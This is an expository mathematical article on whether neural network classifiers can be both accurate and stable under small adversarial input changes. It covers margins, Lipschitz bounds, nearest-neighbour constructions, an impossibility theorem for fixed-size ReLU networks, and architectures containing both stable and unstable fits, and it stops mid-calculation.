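# Limits on neural networks that are both accurate and stable under small input changes

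## What it means for a network to be accurate and stable

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it by collecting examples with known labels and adjusting the network's numerical weights until its answers match those labels. A network trained this way can make very few errors on new examples and still give wrong answers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed enough to cause an error but too little for a person to notice.

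In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples by optimising the input instead of the weights, searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the network label it differently. They found one for every image they tried, both in small networks for handwritten digits and in much larger ones for photographs.

Many papers on attacks and defences followed. Researchers also studied the mathematical question of whether the weakness comes from current training methods or follows from fitting a limited amount of data with a network of limited size.

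### Networks, data and distance

Most of the theorems concern ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, each layer takes the outputs of the previous one, and the last layer produces a score. With two classes, the label depends on whether the score exceeds a cut-off, while with more than two, each class gets its own score and the label is the class with the highest.

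A weighted sum is linear and each unit adds one kink, so the network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, whose surface is made of flat facets that meet at creases. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proved the converse, that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) reduced the depth this takes. Two hidden layers (layers between the input and the score) are enough for inputs with up to 11 coordinates. So the network needs few layers, but a surface with many facets may still need many units. A network with a fixed architecture can produce only a limited number of facets, because the designer chooses its number of layers and units in advance and does not enlarge it as data arrive.

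An engineer fits the network to the labelled examples in the training set and checks it on separate labelled examples in the validation set. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including any wrong ones. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network labels correctly.

Whether an input change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. In a digit image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2, while turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both. Neither norm matches human perception well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the norm and the radius (the largest change allowed) as part of the definition of robustness, so a claim that omits them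 is incomplete.

The perturbation radius, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change to an input that the network must withstand. A network is stable at an input if it gives the same label to every point within $\varepsilon$ of that input. The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's label changes, so the network is stable wherever its margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. Class separation is the smallest distance between two inputs with different true labels, so it depends on the data, not on the network.

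Stability alone is of little use, since a network that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere. Robust accuracy measures stability and accuracy together. It is the share of inputs for which the network gives the correct label at every point within the perturbation radius. Those points include the unaltered input, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy.

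A network's accuracy under small, deliberately chosen input changes can fall far below its accuracy on unchanged inputs. One of the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained made no errors on its training set and 1.64% errors on test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (about 1.6 in the ℓ2 norm) reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors, so accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of a network's stability.

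### Two thresholds on a line

Suppose every input is a single number, with class 0 at 0 and class 1 at 1. A classifier with a threshold outputs 1 for any input at or above it. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 both label the two points correctly. But the first has a margin of 0.5 at each point, while the second has a margin of 0.99 at 0 and only 0.01 at 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, robust accuracy is 100% for the first classifier and 50% for the second, because moving an input from 1 to 0.98 changes the second classifier's output. More validation data at 0 and 1 would not reveal the difference, because both classifiers would label all of it correctly.

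A ReLU network with two hidden units can implement either threshold. Its score stays at 0, rises linearly through 1/2 at the threshold, and then stays at 1. A slope of 1 is enough for the threshold at 0.5, but the threshold at 0.99 needs a slope of at least 50, because the score must rise from 1/2 to 1 over a distance of 0.01. This slope is the score's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input.

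If a score clears the cut-off by $m$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$, the margin is at least $m/L$. A small constant therefore guarantees stability, and Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, describe the Lipschitz constant as the most commonly used measure of stability. But a large constant does not imply instability. A score with slope 1,000 centred on 0.5 has the same margins as the gentler one. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness* that one can rescale a network's scores at will without changing any label. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, take the extreme case on the same two points, a rule that jumps at the midpoint. This rule has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet it is flat within 0.5 of each point.

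Training error is zero for both thresholds, so it gives no ground for choosing between them. Adversarial training does. It means training on the worst perturbation found for each example instead of on the example itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty on wrong answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst versions of the two points are 0.1 and 0.9, and both are classified correctly only if the threshold lies between those values. In real networks the inner maximum is hard to find, so engineers approximate it.

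In many dimensions smoothness has a cost that does not show up on a line. Some high-dimensional distributions have a property, isoperimetry, by which any smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. In the form that von Berg and colleagues use, a distribution on $d$-dimensional inputs has it with constant $c$ if every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies, for every $t \ge 0$,

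$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

If $c = L = 1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, then fewer than one input in two million gives a value more than 0.1 from the average. A function that varies this little can hardly give opposite answers on points with random labels, and some lower bounds on network size start from that fact. Points drawn uniformly from a sphere have this property, but a theorem that assumes it applies only to data that have it.

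### Why finite data alone do not force instability

Suppose training examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The nearest-neighbour rule gives any input the label of the closest training example, so it labels every training example correctly. It also gives any point $x'$ less than $r$ from a training example $x$ the same label as $x$. Any example with a different label is at least $2r$ from $x$, and therefore more than $r$ from $x'$, so the example closest to $x'$ must share the label of $x$. Lassance and colleagues record the same fact. The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it works in any norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

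If two examples with different labels lie exactly $2r$ apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep those labels under all input changes up to a size larger than $r$. Balls of radius greater than $r$ around the two examples overlap, and a point in the overlap would need both labels. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) note this in *The Cost of Robustness* when they set the range of their theorems.

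A large enough ReLU network can imitate the rule. Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026), in *Random Voronoi Networks*, give a three-layer construction, with several older relatives. Whether $x$ lies closer to example $a$ than to example $b$ looks like a quadratic question, but the squares cancel:

$$\|x-b\|_2^2-\|x-a\|_2^2 \;=\; 2(a-b)^\top x+\|b\|_2^2-\|a\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum plus a constant, so a single unit can compare two examples. The first layer has one unit for each ordered pair of examples $(a, b)$. It outputs how much farther $a$ is from the input than $b$, in squared distance, or zero if $a$ is not farther. The second layer has one unit per example. It adds up these amounts for its example and outputs 1 if the total is zero, falling to 0 once the total reaches a chosen width. The last layer attaches the labels. Verma and colleagues prove that the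 network agrees with the nearest-neighbour rule at any input without ties, if the width is at most the gap between the two smallest squared distances.

That gap varies from input to input, but a single width works for all the balls. At a point within $\rho < r$ of a training example, the squared distance to any example with a different label exceeds the squared distance to that training example by at least $(2r-\rho)^2-\rho^2 = 4r(r-\rho)$. Any width up to this bound sets the output for every wrong label to zero, and ties between examples with the same label are harmless.

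This construction requires a large network, with $N(N-1)$ units in the first layer for $N$ examples, or about 3.6 billion for 60,000 images. Kim and colleagues' construction needs only a number of parameters roughly proportional to $N$, for any radius smaller than $r$. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that on certain data every network of a fixed architecture is inaccurate or unstable. Neither construction contradicts this theorem, because in both the network grows with the data.

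### Unseen inputs are harder

The guarantee covers only the balls around the training examples. Let class 0 fill the interval from 0 to 0.4 and class 1 the interval from 0.6 to 1, and let the training set hold one example of each, at 0 and at 0.6. The nearest-neighbour rule then puts its threshold at 0.3. Both examples have a margin of 0.3, but the rule assigns an unseen class 0 input at 0.35 to class 1. A threshold at 0.5 would label every possible input correctly and be stable at any radius below 0.1, but two examples are too few to locate it.

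When the classes are separated, a classifier with full robust accuracy always exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which also measures class separation in image data sets, proves this with a rule that assigns each input to the class with the closest member, counting every possible member and not just the sampled ones. The rule requires full knowledge of the classes and differs from the nearest-neighbour rule on any finite sample. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives a similar warning about its own existence result, which does not establish how easily a robust function could be learned from examples.

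Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability. It may be higher for low robust error than for low standard error. The network may also have to be larger. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network of moderate size can correctly label every point in the balls around the training examples. They also show that low robust error on unseen inputs can require a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension, even when the classes are separated.

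The nearest-neighbour argument fails when labels are noisy. If inputs in the same region can have either label, then with enough samples almost every example there has one with the opposite label arbitrarily close to it, and the separation shrinks towards zero. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proved, under regularity conditions, that a rule using a constant number of neighbours then loses all its robustness in the large-sample limit, though its standard accuracy may stay quite high.

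### The order of "for every" and "there exists"

The order of the quantifiers usually explains why existence proofs like these are compatible with impossibility theorems that seem to contradict them. For example, if every student taking an exam has some question they cannot answer, each question may still have some student who can answer it. It is a much stronger claim that there is a single question no student can answer, and only that claim would give a teacher reason to drop a question.

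Impossibility theorems about learning differ in how much they rule out. The no-free-lunch theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that for every learning algorithm and every sample size, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the algorithm falls short of the best available classifier by a stated amount. That distribution may depend on the algorithm, and another algorithm may do well on it. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues rules out every network of a given size, however it is trained, but it fixes the size before the number of samples, so someone who chooses the size after seeing the data can avoid this limit. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that an unstable fit exists alongside a stable one with the same architecture. Training might produce the unstable one, but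 this result alone does not show that it must.

We can therefore identify the resource in short supply by checking what a theorem holds fixed and what it allows to grow. There may be too few samples to locate the boundary between the classes, as with the two examples on the line. The network may be too small to represent a boundary that stays far enough from both classes. Or there may be enough data and a good network of the right size, but no feasible way to compute it. If the classes lie closer together than $2\varepsilon$, no boundary can stay $\varepsilon$ away from both, and more data, larger networks and faster computers won't help.

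## Data on which every network of a fixed size is inaccurate or unstable

Bastounis and colleagues constructed data that a network with one working unit per hidden layer can label correctly, however many examples there are. Labelling the data both correctly and stably requires a network whose size grows with the number of distinct examples, so with enough data every network of a fixed size is inaccurate or unstable. The theorem first appeared in a 2021 preprint, and the journal version followed in November 2025.

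### Stripes that narrow towards zero

The true label depends only on the first coordinate of the input, $x_1$. Choose a number $a$ between 1/2 and 1, and cut the interval from 0 to $a$ at $a/2$, $a/3$, $a/4$ and so on. The stripes between the cuts get narrower towards zero, and the label alternates between 0 and 1 from one stripe to the next. Each stripe holds one data point. Point $k$ has

$$x_1=\frac{a}{k+1-\kappa}$$

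where $\kappa$, a number between 1/4 and 3/4, fixes the point's position within its stripe.

The second coordinate gives the label away. It is 0 at every point with label 0 and a small positive number $\delta$ at every point with label 1. Any further coordinates are 0. With $a = 1$ and $\kappa = 1/2$, the data look like this:

| Point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | Distance to the nearest stripe edge |
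|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.400 | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.222 | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.022 |
| 33 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

A network can output $x_2/\delta$, which equals the label at every point, without using $x_1$. This takes one ReLU unit in each hidden layer, so every architecture with at least one hidden layer contains such a network. Its standard accuracy is 100% on the training set, the validation set and all future samples. But its score crosses the cut-off of 1/2 at $x_2 = \delta/2$, so its margin is $\delta/2$ everywhere, and $\delta$ can be as small as we like. Bastounis and colleagues describe the second coordinate as a feature that correlates well with the label but is unstable.

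### The theorem

Given a striped labelling rule, a norm and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the theorem provides probability distributions over the points above, with $\delta = \varepsilon/2$ for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The network's depth and widths are chosen afterwards, so the result holds for every architecture with the same distribution, given enough samples.

Suppose an engineer draws $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples independently from one of these distributions. The network has $L-1$ hidden layers with $N_1, \dots, N_{L-1}$ units. Let $p$ be the failure probability we tolerate and $q$ the number of unstable examples we want to guarantee. The theorem applies when

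$$r+s \;\ge\; C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}$$

for a fixed constant $C$. With probability above $1-p$, three things then hold together.

(i) Some network of the chosen architecture labels every training and validation example correctly. It also minimises every training cost that is zero exactly when the outputs equal the labels. The data are not degenerate either. Within the training set and within the validation set, distinct examples lie at least $2\tau$ apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and the true label is constant within $\tau$ of each example, where

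$$\tau=\Big(\frac{C\max(r,s)}{p}\Big)^{-4}$$

(ii) For every network of that architecture, however it was trained, at least $q$ of the examples have a mislabelled point within $\varepsilon$. The same change to the input, altering at most two coordinates, causes the error on all $q$ examples. Applying a cut-off or any other monotonic function to the score does not prevent these errors.

(iii) A different network, with other dimensions, gives the correct label at every point within $\tau$ of every example.

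Part (ii) does not assume that the network labels the unaltered examples correctly. A network can satisfy it by mislabeling those examples, so the conclusion is "inaccurate or unstable".

### Counting straight pieces

Subtracting $\delta$ from the second coordinate of every point with label 1 puts all the points on one line. Their true labels don't change, because they depend only on $x_1$. A network that still classifies every point correctly must reproduce the alternating labels using $x_1$ alone.

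Along a line, a ReLU network's score consists of straight pieces. Each of the $N_1$ units in the first layer switches on or off at most once along the line, so there are at most $N_1+1$ stretches on which the layer acts linearly. On each stretch, each unit in the second layer switches at most once, which divides the stretch into at most $N_2+1$ parts, and so on through the layers. The score therefore has at most $(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$ pieces, which is the product in the sample condition. A straight piece crosses the cut-off at most once, so if three neighbouring points with labels 0, 1, 0 fall on the same piece, the network gets at least one of them wrong.

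Telgarsky (2015) used the same kind of count in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* to show that shallow networks can need exponentially more units than deep ones. On $n$ points with alternating labels, a ReLU network with $l$ layers of at most $m$ units mislabels at least a fraction $(n-4(2m)^l)/(3n)$, which approaches one third as $n$ grows. A small network therefore cannot fit these data. Bastounis and colleagues add a second coordinate that makes the data easy to fit, so the errors appear only after a perturbation.

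Suppose a network labels all the examples correctly. The points with label 0 are already on the line, so the network labels those correctly. Any error on the line must then be at a point with label 1, which the network labelled correctly before a shift of $\delta$ moved it onto the line. The proof also covers networks that make errors at or very near points with label 0, where a tiny shift along $x_1$ is enough to cause an error.

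### A network with ten hidden units

A network with one hidden layer of ten units has at most 11 pieces. The lemma in the proof allows three points per piece, so the network must make an error on 33 alternating points.

That lemma's bound can be tightened. A continuous score with 11 pieces crosses the cut-off at most 11 times, so its labels along the line form at most 12 runs, and the network must mislabel at least one of 13 points whose labels alternate. With 33 such points, it mislabels at least 11. If the network fits all 33 examples, those 11 are among the 16 points with label 1. Its robust accuracy on the 33 examples, at a perturbation radius of $\delta$, is then at most 22/33, or two thirds.

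Is the perturbation small compared with the distances between the classes? For the first $K$ points, Bastounis and colleagues prove that the true label is constant within

$$\frac{1}{(4K+3)(4K+4)}$$

of each point in the ℓ∞ norm. For $K=33$ this is $1/(135\cdot136)$, about $5.4\times10^{-5}$. It is a worst case over $a$ and $\kappa$, and for the values in the table above the true figure is about $4.4\times10^{-4}$. So we can set $\delta = 5\times10^{-5}$. The change that defeats the ten-unit network then stays well inside the region where the true label is constant.

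A larger network withstands that change. The construction in the proof places a bump over each point with label 1, using four ReLU units. Write $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$ and choose $b_1>b_2>b_3>b_4$ around the point. The bump is

$$\frac{\rho(b_1-x_1)-\rho(b_2-x_1)}{b_1-b_2}-\frac{\rho(b_3-x_1)-\rho(b_4-x_1)}{b_3-b_4}$$

Each bump equals 1 between $b_3$ and $b_2$ and falls to 0 at $b_4$ and $b_1$. Sixteen bumps take 64 units. Any network with a single hidden layer needs at least 31 units, because 33 alternating points require 32 crossings and therefore 32 pieces. The bump network's output does not depend on $x_2$, so changing $x_2$ cannot affect it.

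### Where the exponents come from

The examples in the theorem are sampled at random, and a small network could handle repeated draws of the same few points. Bastounis and colleagues therefore use a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives points late in the sequence a fairly large share of the probability. Points $2j-1$ and $2j$ together have probability proportional to $j^{-3/2}$, split equally between them. The first two points get 38% of the probability and the next two get 14%. After that the shares fall so slowly that the average index of a sampled point is infinite.

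Pair $j$ is likely to appear among $n$ draws if $n\,j^{-3/2}$ is at least about 1, which holds for $j$ up to roughly $n^{2/3}$. So $n$ draws produce on the order of $n^{2/3}$ distinct points. The equal split within pairs ensures that a fixed share of neighbouring sampled points have opposite labels. To force $q$ errors, the number of label alternations must exceed a multiple of $q$ times the number of pieces, so $n$ must exceed a multiple of that product raised to the power 3/2.

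The separation $\tau$ follows from the same distribution. The chance that a draw lands beyond point $k$ falls only as $k^{-1/2}$, so the farthest of $n$ sampled points has an index of order $n^2$. Stripe $k$ is about $1/k^2$ wide, so the narrowest sampled stripe is about $n^{-4}$ wide.

The value 3/2 is a choice, since the supporting lemma covers any exponent $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. The same reasoning gives a sample condition with power $\gamma$ and a separation with power $2/(\gamma-1)$. At $\gamma=1.25$ the theorem would need fewer samples, but the stripes would shrink as the eighth power of the sample count.

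### Which networks the condition reaches

Bastounis and colleagues give no number for $C$, but the inequalities that define it imply a value of about 4 million. The table shows the required number of samples for $q=1$ and $p=1/2$.

| Hidden layers | Pieces, at most | Samples if $C$ were 1 | Samples with the proof's $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 10 units | 11 | 36 | $1.4\times10^{8}$ |
| 1 layer of 1,000 units | 1,001 | $3.2\times10^{4}$ | $1.3\times10^{11}$ |
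| 2 layers of 100 units | 10,201 | $1.0\times10^{6}$ | $4.1\times10^{12}$ |
| 10 layers of 1,000 units | $1.0\times10^{30}$ | $1.0\times10^{45}$ | $4.0\times10^{51}$ |

For very small networks, the condition is much stricter than necessary. A hundred draws give about 37 distinct points on average, which is normally enough to make every network with ten hidden units inaccurate or unstable. The constant $C$ is large mostly because one step of the proof uses a loose variance estimate. The proof also contains a tighter estimate, that the variance is at most the mean, and using it in that step would bring $C$ below 10,000.

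No such repair helps with the last row. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units is modest, with about nine million weights between the hidden layers, yet even with $C=1$ the theorem applies only once there are $10^{45}$ samples. The requirement is this large because it depends on the product of the widths, which grows exponentially with depth. So the theorem gives no information about networks of the size that engineers use. Those networks may well be unstable, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

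The guaranteed separation $\tau$ is also extremely small. With ten hidden units and the fewest samples the condition allows, split equally between training and validation, $\tau$ is about $10^{-59}$. By comparison, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004.

This matters for the contrast between parts (ii) and (iii). If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\tau$, the small networks fail at one radius and the large network succeeds at a much smaller one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for example, neighbours with opposite labels in the first table are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart from the seventh point on, so no network of any size can be stable at all of these points. Choosing $\varepsilon$ below $\tau$ removes the mismatch but makes the perturbations extremely small. A better solution is to use the fact that the large network in the proof ignores $x_2$. Erasing the second coordinate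 therefore does not change its answer for any $\delta$, but the same change makes every small network that fits the data fail.

### How many examples have to fail

Commenting on the theorem, Bastounis and colleagues write that greater success implies more instabilities. This is correct about the number of unstable examples. For a fixed network, the largest $q$ that the condition allows grows as the 2/3 power of the number of samples, so as a share of all samples it shrinks as the $-1/3$ power.

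The share of failures can be small. A network built from 1,000 bumps, with 4,000 units in one hidden layer, can cover the first 2,000 points. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, it is correct and stable at all of them, and 97.6% of samples fall there. Its robust accuracy is therefore at least 97.6%, regardless of sample size. The theorem still holds for this network because a large enough sample will contain rare points on which it fails. "Inaccurate or unstable" here means failing on at least $q$ examples, which is compatible with high robust accuracy on average.

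With the architecture fixed, more training data cannot make a network both fully accurate and fully stable. The theorem allows an arbitrarily large training set and a single validation example, in which case nearly all the guaranteed failures lie next to training examples, so the problem is not one of generalising to new data. The claim that more data can make the instability worse is true only in the sense that a larger sample contains more of the rare points. More data do not lower the robust accuracy of a given network on the distribution.

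### Whether adversarial training can help

Part (ii) covers every network of the given architecture, so it holds for any training method. Once there are enough samples, adversarial training cannot produce a network of that size that is correct everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of every example. Bastounis and colleagues go further and infer that adversarial training "will reduce the performance if it increases the stability".

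That inference is too strong. For $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$ and $\delta=5\times10^{-8}$, the network that outputs $x_2/\delta$ has 100% standard accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because a change of size $\delta$ to the second coordinate flips the answer at every point. A network that uses bumps for the first 2,000 points and the second coordinate for the rest also labels every possible sample correctly, and its robust accuracy is 97.6%. Combining the two takes one unit for $x_2$, one unit that becomes positive when $x_1$ is above a threshold, and a second hidden layer in which the threshold unit suppresses the contribution of $x_2$.

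Both networks fit into the same architecture, with 4,002 units in the first hidden layer and 2 in the second. One is far more stable than the other, with no loss of standard accuracy. The theorem rules out the last step to complete stability. It concerns only which networks exist, not whether adversarial training would find the more stable one.

### How fast the network has to grow

Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that the dimensions of a stable and accurate network must change with the amount of data. This follows for their distributions because a sample of size $n$ contains on the order of $n^{2/3}$ alternating points, and a network with one hidden layer needs at least that order of units to classify them all correctly once the second coordinate is removed. The network in part (iii) is much larger, with about two units for each of $C(\max(r,s)/p)^2$ stripes, because it covers every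 stripe that the sampling is likely to reach, including those that end up with no examples.

Adding layers can make the necessary growth much slower. Telgarsky showed that 2 units in each of $2k$ layers are enough to fit $2^k$ evenly spaced points with alternating labels. The construction repeatedly applies one function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Each repetition doubles the number of teeth in the zigzag. For 1,024 points this takes 20 layers and 40 units, while a single hidden layer would need at least 1,022 units. The zigzag crosses the cut-off midway between neighbouring points, so the margins are as large as the spacing permits. The result does not apply directly to the stripes of Bastounis and colleagues, which are not evenly spaced. But it shows that the necessary growth can be proportional to the logarithm of the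 number of points if the designer is free to add layers.

Kim and colleagues report that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to fit any $N$ distinct points with arbitrary labels. So in general a network has to grow with the data even when stability is not required. The striped data are unusual because a network of fixed size can fit any number of the points, so any growth they require is due to stability.

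By contrast, when two classes fill separate intervals on a line, one well-placed threshold separates them, however many samples there are. A network must grow with the sample only if new samples keep revealing finer structure, as they do when the stripes narrow without end.

Some measurements on image data are consistent with the theorem. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the MNIST handwritten digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted their training data. They estimated stability by searching for adversarial perturbations, and found that it rose with width. The CIFAR-10 networks included convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, with widths from 128 to 1,024. I don't think these results support the piece-counting argument, though.

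The theorem's condition requires far more than the 60,000 training images used, and stability rose with test accuracy, so the wider networks may simply have learned better decision boundaries. The law of robustness, a separate result on network size, is closer to this setting.

### One pattern of data

The theorem provides uncountably many labelling rules and, for each of them, uncountably many distributions, but they all follow one pattern with two adjustable numbers. Changing $a$ stretches the stripes, and changing $\kappa$ shifts the points within them. Every distribution is supported on a sequence of isolated points in a plane. The theorem shows that on some distributions, networks of any fixed architecture are inaccurate or unstable, but it gives no reason to think that this is true of typical distributions.

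Applying the argument to photographs would require showing that their true classes alternate along some line more often than the network has pieces, and that a fragile feature reveals the label at each of those alternations. Bastounis and colleagues do not attempt this. They note that their result does not depend on the input dimension. It holds even in two dimensions, so it does not rely on the high-dimensional geometry behind many other explanations of adversarial examples.

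The limit is also specific to piecewise linear networks. Away from the stripe edges, the true label is 1 exactly when $\sin(\pi a/x_1)$ is positive, so a short formula describes the whole pattern. Bastounis and colleagues expect their technique to extend to leaky and parameterised ReLU units, which are also piecewise linear but have a small or adjustable slope where the ordinary ReLU is flat.

Bastounis and colleagues present the result as a paradox in which stable networks exist but modern algorithms do not compute them. In this theorem, the stable network lies outside the fixed architecture, so no algorithm restricted to that architecture could return it. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not make the instability problem unsolvable, but say that overcoming it will require a change of method. Engineers already make part of that change when they choose larger networks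 for larger data sets. Another theorem in the same paper addresses whether an algorithm can compute a suitable network even when one exists.

Bastounis and colleagues refer to Liu and Hansen for the existence of stable networks on whole classification problems, not just on finite sets of examples. A larger architecture removes the obstacle described here, but it can still contain an unstable network that fits the data alongside the stable one, as in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*.

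## Architectures that contain both a stable and an unstable fit

Even if an architecture is large enough to contain a stable fit, training still has to find it. Theorem 1 of *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* describes data for which a single architecture contains two perfect fits. One has a positive margin at every input, while the other has a margin of zero at about half of them.

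### Data on the corners of a cube

The inputs have $n$ coordinates and lie on the sphere of radius 1. Class 1 consists of the $2^n$ points whose coordinates all equal $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. These points are the corners of a cube inscribed in the sphere, and they share half of the probability equally. The other half goes to class 0, whose inputs lie on the part of the sphere where at least one coordinate is larger than $(1+g)/\sqrt n$ in absolute value, with $g$ between 0 and $\sqrt n-1$. The two classes are therefore at least $g/\sqrt n$ apart. Class 0 can have any distribution over its region, so there are uncountably many distributions of this kind.

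Both networks measure how far an input sticks out of a cube. With $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$ as before, their score is

$$s(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\rho(x_i-b)+\rho(-x_i-b)\big]$$

This takes two ReLU units per coordinate. The label is 1 if the score is zero, which means every coordinate lies between $-b$ and $b$, and 0 if the score is negative.

The unstable network has $b=1/\sqrt n$. Every corner passes the test with all its coordinates exactly at the limit, and every class 0 input fails it, so the network labels every possible sample correctly. However, its decision boundary runs through the corners. The stable network has $b=(1+g/2)/\sqrt n$, which moves the boundary outward to the middle of the gap and gives every input a margin of at least $g/(2\sqrt n)$.

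For $n=10$ and $g=1$, the corners have coordinates of ±0.316 and each class 0 input has at least one coordinate beyond ±0.632. The stable network's limit is 0.474, so its margin is at least 0.158. Both networks have 20 hidden units. Every architecture with at least $2n$ units in its first hidden layer contains both networks, however many samples we draw.

### How many inputs fail, and how easily

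Of $M$ training and validation examples drawn in total, at least $(1/2-q)M$ belong to class 1 with probability at least $1-e^{-2q^2M}$. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value. With $M=1{,}000$ and $q=0.1$, the chance of fewer than 400 class 1 examples is at most $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. The unstable network has a margin of zero at every class 1 example drawn.

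Almost any small change flips the label. At the corner where all coordinates are positive, a small perturbation keeps the input inside the cube only if it raises no coordinate. A random perturbation meets this condition with probability $1/2^n$, so in dimension 10 it flips the label with probability 1,023/1,024. The same holds at the other corners, with the signs changed.

A single perturbation also flips nearly all the corners at once. It fails only at the corner whose signs are all opposite to its own, so in dimension 10 it flips 1,023 of the 1,024 corners. By the theorem, one random perturbation flips all $m$ given examples with probability at least $1-m/2^n$, which is about 61% for 400 examples in dimension 10.

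Standard accuracy on the training and validation sets cannot reveal this instability, but one round of random noise would, because almost every direction on the cube flips the label. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network, by contrast, withstood random noise, so the directions that flip its labels must be rare.

### Small weights and small Lipschitz constants

The two networks have the same weights and differ only in their biases, the constants that the units add. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by a positive number $\kappa$ rescales the score without changing any label. The biases then differ by $\kappa g/(2\sqrt n)$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a small $\kappa$. In the ten-dimensional example with $\kappa=0.001$, the difference is 0.00016. However, the stable network's biases are still 50% larger than the unstable network's, because $\kappa$ scales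 both equally.

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Here the penalty cannot favour the stable network, because both networks have the same weights. If the penalty includes the biases, it favours the unstable network, whose biases are smaller.

A small $\kappa$ also gives the score a small Lipschitz constant $L$. This guarantees a margin of $m/L$, where $m$ is the distance between the score and the cut-off. But every corner has a score exactly at the cut-off, so $m=0$ and the guaranteed margin is zero for any $L$. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* concludes that constraints on weights and Lipschitz constants do not remove the instability.

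That conclusion depends on the loss. The theorem covers losses that compare the final label, 0 or 1, with the true label, regardless of how close the score is to the cut-off. Engineers usually train on the score itself, often with the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$ for a score $s$ and a label $y$ of 1 or −1. If a decision boundary runs through an example, its score is zero and its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The unstable network therefore has an average logistic loss of at least 0.35, while other networks of the same architecture get close to zero.

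A network can still have both a low logistic loss and a tiny margin, but only if its score changes steeply with the input. If the score is on the correct side of the cut-off by at least 1 at every example, a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees a margin of at least 0.1. So with common losses, limiting the Lipschitz constant helps prevent tiny margins.

### Certifying a network on finite data

A certificate is a proof that a network assigns the same label to every point within a stated radius of a given input. Part (iii) of the theorem concerns what certificates for all the available data imply about future inputs.

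It first shows that the stable network is unstable on other distributions, which put class 1 on the corners of the larger cube. This result is weak because the distribution depends on the network. Any network that uses both labels has a decision boundary, and someone who knows where the boundary is can place data on it.

The second result is more informative. Move $k$ of the $2^n$ corners outward until they lie on the stable network's boundary, and leave the rest where they are. Each corner has probability $1/2^{n+1}$, so a sample of $M$ examples misses all the moved ones with probability

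$$\Big(1-\frac{k}{2^{n+1}}\Big)^M$$

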